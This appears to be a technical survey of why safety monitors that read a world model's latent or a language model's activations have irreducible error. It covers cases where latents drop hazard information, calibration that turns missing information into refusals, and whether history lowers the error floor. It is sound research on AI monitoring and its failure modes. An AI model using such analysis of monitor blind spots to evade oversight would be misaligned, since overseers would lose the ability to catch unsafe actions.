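The right soft labels for monitoring are hard to get. If three out of ten people call a scene unsafe, the resulting label of 0.3 reflects people's uncertainty given the scene. The monitor's minimum error depends instead on the probability that the scene is unsafe given the latent. Estimating that probability requires a classifier on the latent, which brings back the original problem.

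*The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) warns that even perfectly calibrated soft labels can give a badly wrong estimate of the floor. Scores are calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are unsafe. In the file example, 30% of the runs are unsafe, so scoring every run 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. But it gives an estimated floor of 0.30 for every latent, including the flipped bit, whose floor is 0.10. The same paper cites a case in which human soft labels for a set of photographs put the Bayes error above the test error of a leading classifier, which is impossible for the true value.

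### Wax on a hotplate, rice in a bottle

There is no reliable general estimator of lost safety information, so researchers have turned to systems where they know what is missing. Kim and colleagues built two such systems. The first has an estimation gap, meaning that the robot's observations do not show whether the present state is unsafe. For example, a colour image does not show the temperature of wax. The second has a prediction gap, meaning that the observations show a failure once it has happened but give too little warning of it. This can happen when a robot handles an opaque bottle that may or may not contain rice.

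They first tested the observations by training linear probes for each task on the world model's encoding of a single observation. They divided the estimated information by H(Y), so a score of 1 means the probe removes all uncertainty about the label.

| Input to the probe | Wax: share of label information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of label information | Rice: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
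| Colour image | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| Infrared image (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 | 0.838 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.995 |

For the wax, the information estimate separates the two cameras far more clearly than accuracy does.

All the information figures are lower bounds, and the infrared row illustrates how loose they can be. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. The infrared image therefore determines the label, and its true share is 1. The fifth missing from the estimate must be due to the encoder, the linear probe or the small sample (they kept only four of the 40 wax trajectories in this test for evaluation). The colour figure may be too low for the same reasons. A better argument that colour images lack the temperature is that the camera doesn't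 measure it.

These probes used single images, but the filter that ran on the robot read a recurrent latent, which the world model updates at every step from the latent's previous value, the last action and the new image. This latent could in principle encode how long the pan has been on the hotplate, so a poor probe score on one image does not prove that the filter's input lacked that information.

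Kim and colleagues tested a recurrent latent in a simulated version of the task, where a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone and looks burnt in colour images only after it leaves. After five steps of history, the colour-only latent still led to false "unsafe" verdicts in 10.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% with infrared. But five steps is a short history for this task, because under the simulation's equations heat changes by at most 0.015 in that time, and the limit is 0.8. The safety policy trained on the colour-only latent kept the vehicle in the hot zone, where the damage never becomes visible in colour images.

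In the wax trials, the robot's ordinary controller held the pan on the hotplate, and the filter had to take over and lift it. The colour-only filter failed in 17 of 20 trials (85%). A third world model also received only colour images, but it was trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from them. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although a probe on its encoder found no more information about the current label than before (0.15). The colour images therefore contained enough information for a filter to succeed in these trials. Much of the colour-only filter's failure came from its backup policy, which had not learned that lifting the pan helps.

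With infrared supervision, the robot needs the infrared camera only during training, but the resulting filter acts more cautiously than one that receives infrared images. It took over at an average wax brightness of 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208. The filter that received infrared images took over at 0.695 ± 0.073, just below the limit of 0.75. The trials favour a cautious filter because the pan would always have overheated if left alone, so lifting it too soon never counted as a mistake.

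Kim and colleagues looked for prediction gaps by giving each world model three steps of real history and having it predict whether the next 16 steps would be safe. For the rice, the models had nearly the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall: 0.988 with colour alone and 0.991 with touch added. The two models disagreed in only about 1% of all cases, judging by the reported error rates, and the one with touch was right in 75% of those. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide a gap that matters a great deal in the few moments before a spill.

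### Calibration turns missing information into refusals

For the rice, Kim and colleagues made the filter stricter with conformal calibration and left the world model unchanged. They recorded 50 pours that ended in a spill, took the highest spill probability the world model had predicted for each, and set the alarm threshold at the sixth lowest of those values. If a new spill comes from the same distribution, its value is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and the filter allows the pour is at most 6 in 51 (12%).

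The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had given many real spills a very low probability. The researchers then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one. Both filters let 14% of the full bottles spill, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch let the robot pour in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%.

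The colour-only filter stopped 86% of the dangerous pours and 82% of the harmless ones, a difference of 4 points. With touch, the difference was 46 points. Both filters met their calibration target, but the colour-only filter did so mainly by stopping most pours.

Conformal calibration controls the miss rate on any latent and with any score, even a useless one, as long as the new hazards resemble the calibration hazards. Missing information then causes the monitor to refuse safe actions. A badly trained classifier has the same effect, so a high refusal rate could have either cause.

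The guarantee is also an average over all hazards, so the miss rate for some kinds can be much higher. In the ball-and-maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, the filter on the planner's latent missed 1.8% of all hazards at the 2% level, but 15.3% of those caused by the randomly placed block. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated on random actions and left the extension to planner-chosen actions for future work.

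### Counting mixed cells

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure of aliasing called the fiber defect, which would avoid the ambiguity because it doesn't depend on a trained classifier. A fiber is the set of all physical states that an encoder maps to one latent, and the defect is the largest drop in true safety from a chosen reference state to another state on the same fiber. Computing it requires the true physical state, which a robot's logs rarely contain. The paper also criticises information estimates for ignoring how the missing quantity changes over time. A quantity that fades reduces the filter's safety margin by only a limited amount, but a hidden one that keeps growing can make every monitor of latents and actions fail.

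The November 2026 paper by Mootz and colleagues instead uses the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous transition. Computing the overlap requires only logged transitions labelled safe or hazardous.

The proof that this share is a minimum takes only a few lines. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards, and take any filter that makes one decision per cell. To accept no hazard, it has to refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, and with those cells it refuses all the safe transitions in them. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

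(sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of all a_j),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches the minimum.

Suppose three cells hold 50 safe transitions and no hazards, 30 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and 20 safe transitions and 19 hazards. The last two cells contain hazards, so the overlap is 50 of the 100 safe transitions, or 0.5. A filter that accepts the middle cell misses 1 hazard in 20 and refuses only 20% of the safe transitions. A single hazard can raise the overlap a lot, here from 0.2 to 0.5. This is appropriate for a filter that must never miss a hazard, but it makes the measure sensitive to rare events and labelling mistakes.

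The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Mootz and colleagues divided 96,000 transitions among 100 clusters of latents and 9 bins of actions, or about 107 transitions per cell. The planner's latent had an overlap of 0.96 to 0.97, depending on the random start of the clustering. With 200 clusters, the overlap fell to between 0.84 and 0.86. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution and on the same data, but it doesn't estimate the error floor. It also doesn't limit a trained classifier, which reads the latent itself and can separate cases within a cell.

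### Three ways to encode the block

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three encoders that receive the same observations but differ in where the designer brings in the safety labels.

In the first design, the world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier learns to read its latent of 192 numbers, called the planner latent. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the safety label during training, which should push its encoder to keep safety information. The resulting latent is called the jointly trained latent. The third design leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the safety labels. Its output, the safety latent, has 20 numbers, 16 of which come from the images. The planner uses the original latent in all three designs.

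They then trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at the 2% miss level. They also ran the planner with each filter and counted how often the ball reached a reachable goal. In the planner runs, the filter for the safety latent used the classifier trained together with its encoder.

| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs separated | Goals reached |
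| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner latent | 0.96–0.97 | 0.302 | 0.153 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.94–0.96 | 0.318 | 0.116 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Safety latent | 0.44–0.46 | 0.161 | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The filter using the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the filters using the other two latents. With it, the planner reached the same share of goals as without a filter (0.72), and collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%. The ball touched a wall in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters, but those filters stopped the ball before it reached most goals.

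The separate encoder recovered the block's position from the same images, so the planner's encoder must have discarded it. Training a second encoder can therefore both recover lost information and show that the first encoder discarded it. If the second encoder fails too, its training may have gone wrong, or the observation may lack the information, in which case the engineer may need a new sensor, like the touch sensor for the rice.

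Adding the labels to the world model's own training helped very little, but this was only one training run with one weighting of the safety loss, so it is weak evidence about joint training in general. A separate encoder also has drawbacks. The robot has to run a second network, and training the encoder only on collisions does nothing to make it keep information relevant to a different hazard.

One of their control experiments shows that the refusal rates should not be read as information limits. They trained the same small classifier on the full simulator state, including the positions of the ball and the block. The simulation is deterministic, so this state and the action determine whether the action is a hazard, and a perfect classifier would refuse no safe actions. Theirs refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% when trained on the safety latent. The latent, a learned 20-number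 summary, cannot contain more information about the hazard than the full state, but it can be easier for a small network to use.

The classifier refused 30.2% of safe actions on the planner latent, only 4.3 points more than in that control, so the classifier itself may account for most of these refusals. A second control also suggests this. Given only the ball's position and velocity, the classifier refused 55.6% of safe actions. The planner's encoder receives those numbers too, and the scene pairs show that it keeps no usable information about the block. The improvement from 55.6% to 30.2% is therefore probably due to a more convenient format, which may make it easier to judge the distance to the walls, for example. When the allowed miss rate was 20%, refusal rates for the full state and the three latents were nearly the same, between 4.1% and 5.0%.

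### Matched pairs

The scene pairs avoid most of these difficulties because they compare latents directly. The two scenes in a pair differ only in the block's position, which determines whether the action is hazardous. To build the pairs, Mootz and colleagues tried a grid of positions and velocities near the block, kept the 1,794 combinations with opposite outcomes, and drew 600 of them at random. They count a pair as separated if the filter rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

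On the planner latent, the filter separated none of the 600 pairs because the two scenes in a pair typically had nearly identical latents. It refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. The median distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 1/80,000 of the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. This ratio was about 1/90 on the jointly trained latent and 0.88 on the safety latent, so moving the block changed the safety latent nearly as much as switching to an unrelated scene.

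Finding pairs of cases with the same latent and opposite labels is the most direct test of aliasing, because it provides evidence that probes cannot. If such pairs make up a share q of all cases, and both members are equally common, a monitor that reads only the latent has a minimum error of at least q/2. The full and empty rice bottles are close to a physical version of this test, because they look alike and the colour-only filter treated them almost alike.

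Even this is not a complete proof, because the two planner latents in a pair are extremely close but not identical, and a classifier could in principle tell them apart. On a real robot, camera noise would almost certainly hide a difference of one part in 80,000, so a practical test should compare the distance within a pair to the distance between two recordings of the same scene.

Pair tests also don't measure how often the problem occurs. Mootz and colleagues selected scenes in which the block determines the outcome. The planner-latent filter failed on every pair but still caught 98% of hazards in ordinary data. Many of those hazards presumably involved walls, which never move. To calculate the minimum error from a pair test, one must separately estimate q from the situations the system encounters in use.

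This test also requires knowing which variable to change. Pairs that differ only in the block's position can show whether the latent keeps that position, but not whether it keeps other information, such as whether a brake is worn or the floor is slippery. Changing one variable while holding the rest fixed is easy in a simulator and harder on hardware. A pair that the filter fails to separate is evidence of aliasing only if its two latents are close together. On the safety latent, the filter failed to separate 14% of the pairs, but the latents in a typical pair are far apart, so the classifier or its strict threshold are more likely causes than aliasing.

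The scenes in each of the 600 pairs also differ only in the present. For both scenes, Mootz and colleagues rendered an earlier frame and let the ball roll for five simulator steps without a push, while the block stayed in the same place. Testing whether a latent retains a past event, such as an agent reading a confidential file, requires pairs that look the same now but differ in what happened before.

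## When does a record of past steps reduce the minimum error?

Two runs can reach the same internal state through different steps. A record of those steps lets a monitor tell the runs apart, but this lowers the minimum error only if the monitor should treat them differently.

### Histories that change the decision

As before, η(h) is the probability that a case is unsafe given its full history h, and η(z) is its average over the histories that end in the latent z. Suppose η(z) is at most ½, so that the best single-timestep classifier accepts z. A history monitor can improve on this only for histories with η(h) above ½, which it flags. Its error on such a history is 1 − η(h) instead of η(h), so it gains 2η(h) − 1. On average, the floor at this latent therefore falls by

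E[ max(0, 2η(H) − 1) | Z = z ].

When the best classifier flags a latent state z, adding the history H reduces the minimum error at z by E[max(0, 1 − 2η(H)) | Z = z]. History strictly reduces the overall minimum error if and only if, with positive probability, the system reaches a latent state shared by histories with different best decisions.

In the file example, 30% of requests are unsafe, so a monitor that reads only the blank latent has a minimum error of 0.30. A one-bit action log that records whether the agent read a confidential file is enough to lower that minimum to zero.

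Whether a record helps can depend on how errors are weighted. Suppose the log instead records only which of two equally common departments set the task, and 15% of requests are unsafe in one and 45% in the other. The record is informative, but both rates are below 50%, so accepting every request is still the best rule and the minimum error stays at 0.30. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, a monitor should flag whenever η(h) is above ⅓. It then flags every request from the second department, and its average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.425.

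### Repeated readings

Now suppose there is no log, but the latent at each step contains a bit that shows whether the agent read the file. The bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a monitor that sees only one latent has a minimum error of 0.10.

The odds that the agent read the file start at 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, each "read" result multiplies these odds by 9, and each "not read" result divides them by 9. If three readings have independent errors, two or more "read" results raise the odds to at least 27 to 7, and the monitor should flag. With one or none, the odds are at most 3 to 63, and it should accept. This majority vote is wrong when at least two of the three readings are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With five independent readings, the minimum error is 0.009.

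A second reading alone lowers the minimum error from 0.10 to 0.064, because a "not read" after a "read" returns the probability to 30% and changes the decision from flag to accept. If the agent read the file in half of all runs, the second reading would not help. It could only confirm the first or return the probability to 50%, where flagging and accepting are equally likely to be wrong.

Three copies of one reading leave the minimum error at 0.10, because they are all right or all wrong together. Readings of real latents probably fall between identical copies and independent readings, because successive steps of a run share most of their context. Suppose a common fault flips all the readings in 5% of runs, and separate faults bring each reading's total error to 10%. Three readings then give a minimum error of 0.058, and adding more readings cannot bring it below 0.05.

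Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, derive a limit that covers any number of observations. They study a gate that approves or refuses the actions an untrusted system proposes. Take two possible states of the world, and an action that is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Let α be the probability that the gate approves something unsafe in the second state, and β the probability that it refuses the safe action in the first. If δ is the total variation distance between everything the gate could observe in the two states, then

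α + β + δ ≥ 1.

This is the earlier bound on detection rates, applied to a whole record instead of one latent. It also holds when the gate selects its own probes, such as a small test push before a robot carries out the full motion.

Wan and colleagues show that when measurements have independent Gaussian noise, δ grows at most with the square root of the number of observations, T. The bound is δ ≤ d√T/2, where d is the most that any probe can shift the measurement between the two states, in noise standard deviations. If d = 0.1, δ is at most 0.05 after one observation, so a gate with α = 1% must refuse the safe action at least 94% of the time. After 100 observations, this minimum refusal rate falls to 49%. If d = 0, it stays at 99% for any number of observations.

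### Belief states

A monitor that uses the noisy readings needs to store only the number of "read" results minus the number of "not read" results, because this difference determines the odds. The monitor adds one for each new "read" result and subtracts one for each new "not read" result. The difference is a belief state, a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does.

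The general version comes from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The world has a hidden state s. After action a, the state changes to s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent sees observation o′ with probability O(o′|s′). Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, define the belief b(s|h) as the probability of state s given history h. Bayes' rule updates it at each step:

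b′(s′) ∝ O(o′|s′) · Σ_s P(s′|s, a) b(s)

The update uses the action as well as the new observation, so a monitor that lacks the action history generally cannot compute the belief.

In this model, the past affects the future only through the present state. If the safety label depends on that state and what follows, then

η(h) = Σ_s b(s|h) · P(unsafe | s).

Two histories with the same belief therefore have the same η(h). If the latent determines the belief, histories with the same latent also have the same η(h), so adding past steps does not reduce the minimum error. That minimum may still be positive. For instance, after a single "read", there is still a 21% chance that the request is safe, even given a perfect belief state.

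The state must include every past event on which the label depends. A description of the agent's computer as it is now may not show that the agent read a confidential file an hour ago. For the belief to be sufficient in the file example, the state must also include "has read a confidential file".

A latent state can also be sufficient for planning but not for safety monitoring. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes world models, such as MuZero, that learn to predict only what helps a planner reach its goal. These models may store nothing about a hazard that doesn't affect reward.

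Pandya and colleagues point out that one latent of a language-model agent can correspond to several real states, in which case the latent counts as safe only if none of those states is a failure. To simplify their derivation, they treat each latent as a single estimated state, which removes the uncertainty a belief state would include.

### When a recent window is too short

Many monitors read only the last few steps instead of the full record. *Kairos* (Kairos Team, 2026), a report on a world model for robots, gives an exact formula for the error this adds when the goal is to predict a number.

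Let Y be the quantity to predict, H the full record of observations and actions, and W the last w steps of that record. The best prediction in terms of squared error is the conditional average, which is m = E[Y|H] with the full record and m_w = E[Y|W] with the window. Restricting the predictor to the window increases its squared error by

E[ (m − m_w)² ] = E[ Var(m | W) ].

We can prove this by splitting the window predictor's error, Y − m_w, into Y − m and m − m_w. Given any history, Y − m averages to zero and m − m_w is fixed, so the cross term vanishes when we square the sum and average it.

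The theorem requires only that Y has finite variance and that the full record contains the window. It holds regardless of how the world behaves or how the predictor works, so a larger network or more training cannot remove the loss. The loss is zero exactly when the window determines m.

A corollary gives a lower bound. Suppose one particular window occurs with probability p, and an earlier event that it doesn't show splits those cases into shares α and 1 − α, with expected outcomes μ₁ and μ₂. The extra squared error is then at least

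p · α(1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

If the file reading lies outside the window and every window looks the same, p = 1 and the extra squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1² = 0.21.

These results do not directly apply to the error floor. For a yes-or-no label, m is η(h). Merging Sevetlidis's two histories, which have label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, increases the squared error by 0.04 but does not raise the floor.

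Using the window instead of the full record raises the minimum error by at most the square root of the extra squared error, so a window that predicts probabilities almost as well as the full record has only a slightly higher minimum error. To see this, let η_w be the probability given the window, and suppose that η_w ≤ ½. Then 2η(h) − 1 is at most 2(η(h) − η_w), so the gain from history is at most the average of 2·max(0, η(H) − η_w). Deviations above and below η_w balance, so this equals the average of |η(H) − η_w|, which is at most the root mean square of η(H) − η_w. The same argument applies when η_w is above ½. In the file example, the minimum error rises by 0.30, and the bound is √0.21, or about 0.46.

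Short windows work well when the effect of earlier states fades quickly. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that the hidden state can move from any state to any other in one step with probability at least α, and that every observation has probability at least β in every state. Their bound on the reward an agent loses by reading only the last m steps is proportional to (1 − ρ)^(m−1), where ρ = Sαβ and S is the number of states. With two states, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, ρ is 0.12, and adding 18 steps to the window reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

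The file example violates the first assumption. An agent that has read a file cannot return to the state of never having read it, so α = 0, and the bound does not shrink as the window grows. Longer windows also require more training data. With two actions and β = 0.2, each extra step multiplies the data required for the guarantee by more than 100.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that estimates, for each candidate action, the probability of a safety violation within a short horizon. It bases this estimate on a summary of a recent window of observations, actions and rewards, and never computes a belief state. The window is sufficient if it contains everything that matters for the next few steps, but the estimate cannot account for an older event that has left no trace in the window.

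The alternative is a memory that carries information forward from step to step. A second theorem in *Kairos* bounds the prediction error of a model with short-range, mid-range and global memory. It assumes that the global memory contracts, meaning that if two different memory states receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. Contraction keeps old errors from accumulating, but it also makes old events fade. If only the global memory holds the file reading and ρ = 0.99, less than 1% of the reading's trace remains after 500 steps. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for an agent that has to remember one event indefinitely. *Kairos* also cautions that the analysis does not guarantee performance on real robots.

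### A hidden variable that past steps can reveal

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a small system in which a single parameter determines whether memory helps. The system has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and the controller applies an action u:

ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂

ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The state's true safety is h = (1 − x₁) − ℓx₂, where ℓ > 0, and the state is unsafe when h is negative. The encoder keeps only x₁, so the latent is z = x₁.

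If c is not zero, the hidden variable pushes on the visible one. Rearranging the first equation gives

x₂ = (ż − u)/c.

A monitor can recover the hidden variable x₂ from a short history of latents and actions, but not from a single latent. It can estimate ż from two successive latents, and it needs the action u to tell whether a change in z came from u or x₂.

Dividing by c also multiplies the noise by 1/c. Suppose each latent has a random error with standard deviation 0.001, and the latents are 0.1 seconds apart. The estimate of ż then has an error of √2 × 0.001/0.1, or about 0.014. The error in x₂ is also 0.014 when c = 1, but it rises to 1.4 when c = 0.01, which is large enough to hide the difference between safe and unsafe states. Averaging over more steps reduces the noise, but x₂ changes in the meantime. Mootz and colleagues do not determine how long a record the monitor would need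 as c approaches zero.

### A hidden variable that no record of latents reveals

If c = 0, x₂ has no effect on the latent. Let a be negative, so that x₂ grows by itself, and let the controller do nothing (u = 0). Both runs start at x₁ = 0 and stay there. In the first run, x₂ starts at zero and remains zero, so h is always 1. In the second, x₂ starts at a small positive value g and grows as g·e^(−at), so that

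h = 1 − ℓ·g·e^(−at).

With a = −1, ℓ = 0.5 and g = 0.1, this run becomes unsafe after about 3 seconds, and by 5 seconds h has fallen to −6.4.

The latent and the action are zero at every moment of both runs. A monitor that reads the whole record of latents and actions therefore gets the same input from both runs and cannot tell them apart. If a share p of runs are of the second kind, the minimum error after 3 seconds is the smaller of p and 1 − p, however long the record is.

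Prediction errors, a form of outcome history, do not help either. A world model that predicts ż = u is exactly right in both runs, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the model's predictions fail would stay silent as the second run became more dangerous.

Past latents are useful if the hidden variable x₂ decays instead of growing (a > 0), because they show what has been driving it. This is true even with c = 0, when x₂ still has no effect on the latent. A monitor that knows a and b can start from a guess for x₂ and simulate the second equation using the recorded values of x₁. The error in its guess shrinks as e^(−at). If a = 0.8 and the starting value could lie anywhere in a range of width 1.3, the uncertainty falls to 0.024 after 5 seconds.

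Control theorists call a system detectable if every part of its state that does not affect the output decays to zero on its own. The system here is detectable if the hidden variable x₂ decays or affects the latent, but not if x₂ grows and c = 0.

### Safety margins for a lossy latent

A controller can sometimes stay safe without determining the value of the hidden variable. Mootz and colleagues illustrate this by replacing ℓ·x₂ in the safety function with ℓ·tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ. A growing x₂ can then reduce safety by at most ℓ, so the controller can always stay safe by allowing for this worst case and keeping x₁ below 1 − ℓ. This works even though the monitor still cannot distinguish the two runs.

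Their transfer bound generalises this idea. Let φ(z) be a safety score that a filter computes from the latent, and suppose the filter limits how fast the score may fall, so that according to the world model dφ/dt ≥ −α·φ. The constant α is a rate that the designer chooses. The true latent may move differently from the model's prediction by up to γ. If φ changes by at most L per unit of latent, the true score satisfies

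dφ/dt ≥ −α·φ − L·γ.

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so the score cannot fall further. This gives the first margin, σ = Lγ/α, which accounts for errors in the world model.

The second margin is the fiber defect D, the largest drop in true safety from a reference state to another reachable state with the same latent. If φ does not overstate the safety of the reference states, then a trajectory that starts with φ ≥ −σ satisfies

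h ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(σ + D̄)

at all times, where D̄ is the largest defect over all latents. Since −(σ + D̄) is usually negative, the bound alone does not guarantee safety. The designer has to make the filter stricter by the same margin and check that the filter can still enforce the new limit.

In the two-variable system, the latent score can stay positive while the true safety value h becomes negative. Mootz and colleagues set b = 1, ℓ = 0.5, c = 0 and u = 0, start x₁ at 0.5, and let the hidden variable x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The score φ = 1 − z is 0.5 throughout, and the world model is exact, so σ = 0. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the defect is 0.4 and the bound guarantees h ≥ 0.1. With a = 0.25, x₂ rises towards 2 and h falls towards −0.5. The hidden variable is detectable in both cases. Detectability keeps the required margin finite, but that margin may still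 be larger than the system can maintain.

For linear systems, detectability determines whether any margin is enough. Mootz and colleagues assume that h is linear up to a constant, that no hidden mode is exactly on the boundary between growth and decay, and that the starting states and the visible part of the motion stay bounded. Under these assumptions, some finite margin is enough if h does not depend on any growing hidden mode. If h does depend on one, and the starting set contains a small ball around a state whose true safety stays bounded above, no continuous score on the latent can guarantee safety, even if the controller reads the whole history of latents, because the safe and unsafe runs produce identical histories.

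The negative result for nonlinear systems is weaker, because the pair of runs above proves only that such failures can occur, not that every growing hidden variable causes one. The positive result requires only that the hidden part contracts and that its starting values and inputs are bounded. The theory also assumes an encoder without memory, so it does not yet cover the recurrent latents of most robot world models.

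### The cart and the pole

Mootz and colleagues also test their margins on a simulated cart that moves along a track while balancing a pole. The cart is unsafe if it moves more than 2 metres from the centre. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed loses the cart's position. They start two runs with the same pole angle, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with the cart moving, 1.5 metres from the centre. The runs produce identical latents and actions, but the first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

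They then trained 60 small encoders that compress the full physical state to two numbers. Half had an extra training term that rewarded making the cart's position easy to read from the latent.

| Measure | Plain encoders | With position readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average error of the latent model | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
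| Encoders for which the bound leaves a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The latent model's error did not indicate which encoders had kept the cart's position, and it was somewhat larger on average for those that had. The fiber defect separated the two groups without overlap.

These counts depend on the rate α. The bound left a usable region for only 3 of the 30 readout encoders at α = 1, and for all 30 at α = 8. It left none for the plain encoders at any rate tested. However, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment shows which encoders the bound can certify, not which are safer to use. The table omits the one that failed, a plain encoder. In the run where its cart reached the edge of the track, the latent score was still 0.26.

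### Three causes of an error floor

An error floor can have three causes. Let F(Z) be the floor for a monitor that reads the latent, and F(H) the floor for one that reads the complete record of observations and actions. Let X be everything that has happened so far, whether or not anyone recorded it. Then

F(Z) = [F(Z) − F(H)] + [F(H) − F(X)] + F(X).

Each part is zero or positive, because the latent is computed from the record and the record is part of what happened. The first part comes from information that is in the record but not in the latent, the second from information that nobody observed, and the third from outcomes that are not yet determined.

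Changing the label in the file example to "the agent will leak confidential data within five steps" shows all three at once. The log records that the agent read a file in 400 of 1,000 runs. The file was confidential in 300 of those runs, but the log doesn't show which 300 because the files are unmarked. The agent went on to leak the data in 270 of the 300 and happened not to in the other 30.

A monitor with a blank latent accepts every run and makes 270 errors. A monitor with the log flags the 400 runs and makes 130 errors. If it also had a list of the confidential files, it would flag 300 runs and make 30 errors. Avoiding those 30 errors requires waiting to see what the agent does.

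| Cause | Part of the floor in the example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record contains the information, but the latent dropped it | 0.14 | Memory or a better encoder |
| No observation contained the information | 0.10 | A new sensor or data source |
| The outcome is not yet determined | 0.03 | Waiting |

Whether the first cause calls for memory or a better encoder depends on what the past latents contain. In the two-variable system with c ≠ 0, a monitor can work out x₂ from stored latents and actions. With c = 0 and a growing x₂, storing latents does not help. In that case, a better encoder can recover x₂ if the camera shows it and the current encoder discards it. If the camera does not show x₂, the engineer needs a sensor that measures it.

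A monitor can sometimes calculate a quantity from the record even though no sensor measures it, and such cases belong to the first cause. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, for instance, a monitor could calculate the vehicle's heat from its starting heat, the heating rate and the time spent in the hot zone. Adding an infrared camera was simpler, and the safety policy trained with it drove the vehicle out of the zone before it overheated.

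Wan and colleagues list three ways to stay safe if the doubt remains and no new sensor is available. The designer can prove in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur. The monitor can allow only actions that are safe in every state it cannot rule out. If no such action exists, it can hand control to a backup that engineers have separately shown to be safe.

Early warning can be poor even when the outcome is already largely determined. In the rice experiment, the contents of the bottle had already made the spill likely, and a touch sensor could detect them, so the missing information was of the second kind. Even a monitor that has complete information about the present lacks the third kind, for instance when an agent picks its next action partly at random.

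Waiting helps only while someone can still prevent the harm. In the file example, a monitor could let the agent read the file and check again just before the agent sends the email, when its text and recipient are known. If a robot arm is moving too fast to stop by the time the outcome is clear, the monitor has to decide earlier, while it is still uncertain.

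## Do a language model's activations already contain the history?

Mootz and colleagues' theory of safety margins assumes an encoder without memory, but a language model's activations can carry information from earlier tokens. When an agent is about to send an email, a probe on one activation can use the fact that the agent read a confidential file an hour earlier, if the model has carried that fact to the current token.

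### How earlier tokens reach the current one

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps one vector x_t for each token position t and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions. For one of the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel, the update is roughly

x_t ← x_t + Σ_{j ≤ t} α_tj · W x_j

The matrix W comes from training. The weights α_tj are positive, sum to 1, and depend on how well x_t and x_j match. The sum stops at t, so no position receives information from later tokens. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

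If the agent read the file at position j, this fact reaches the current position t only if some head's attention weight α_tj is large enough, or if positions in between pass it on. If the model computes at layer 20 of position j that the file is confidential, later positions cannot receive that result before layer 21, so a probe at layer 10 would find at most traces of less processed text.

An activation is a function of the tokens so far and the model's weights. The weights are fixed for a given model, so by the data processing inequality, the minimum error from reading one activation is at least as high as the minimum error from reading the full context. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that the same holds for reading all the activations so far, since they are also a function of the text.

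The weights matter when the label depends on which model is running. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran the same prompts through 15 models. For every pair of models, there were at least 115 prompts that one refused and the other did not. A text classifier that gives a prompt the same score for every model cannot predict both responses, but a probe can because it reads the activations of the model in question.

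### Usable information

The data processing inequality compares the best possible monitors, and the best possible monitor of the text could run the whole language model. Real text classifiers are often much simpler, and a probe can beat them because it uses computation the model has already done.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues give a way to measure this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let V be the set of predictors that a monitor is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after the best of them has seen Z is

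H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y|Z) ],

where f(Y|Z) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. Let H_V(Y) be the same quantity when the predictors get an empty input. The usable information is

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

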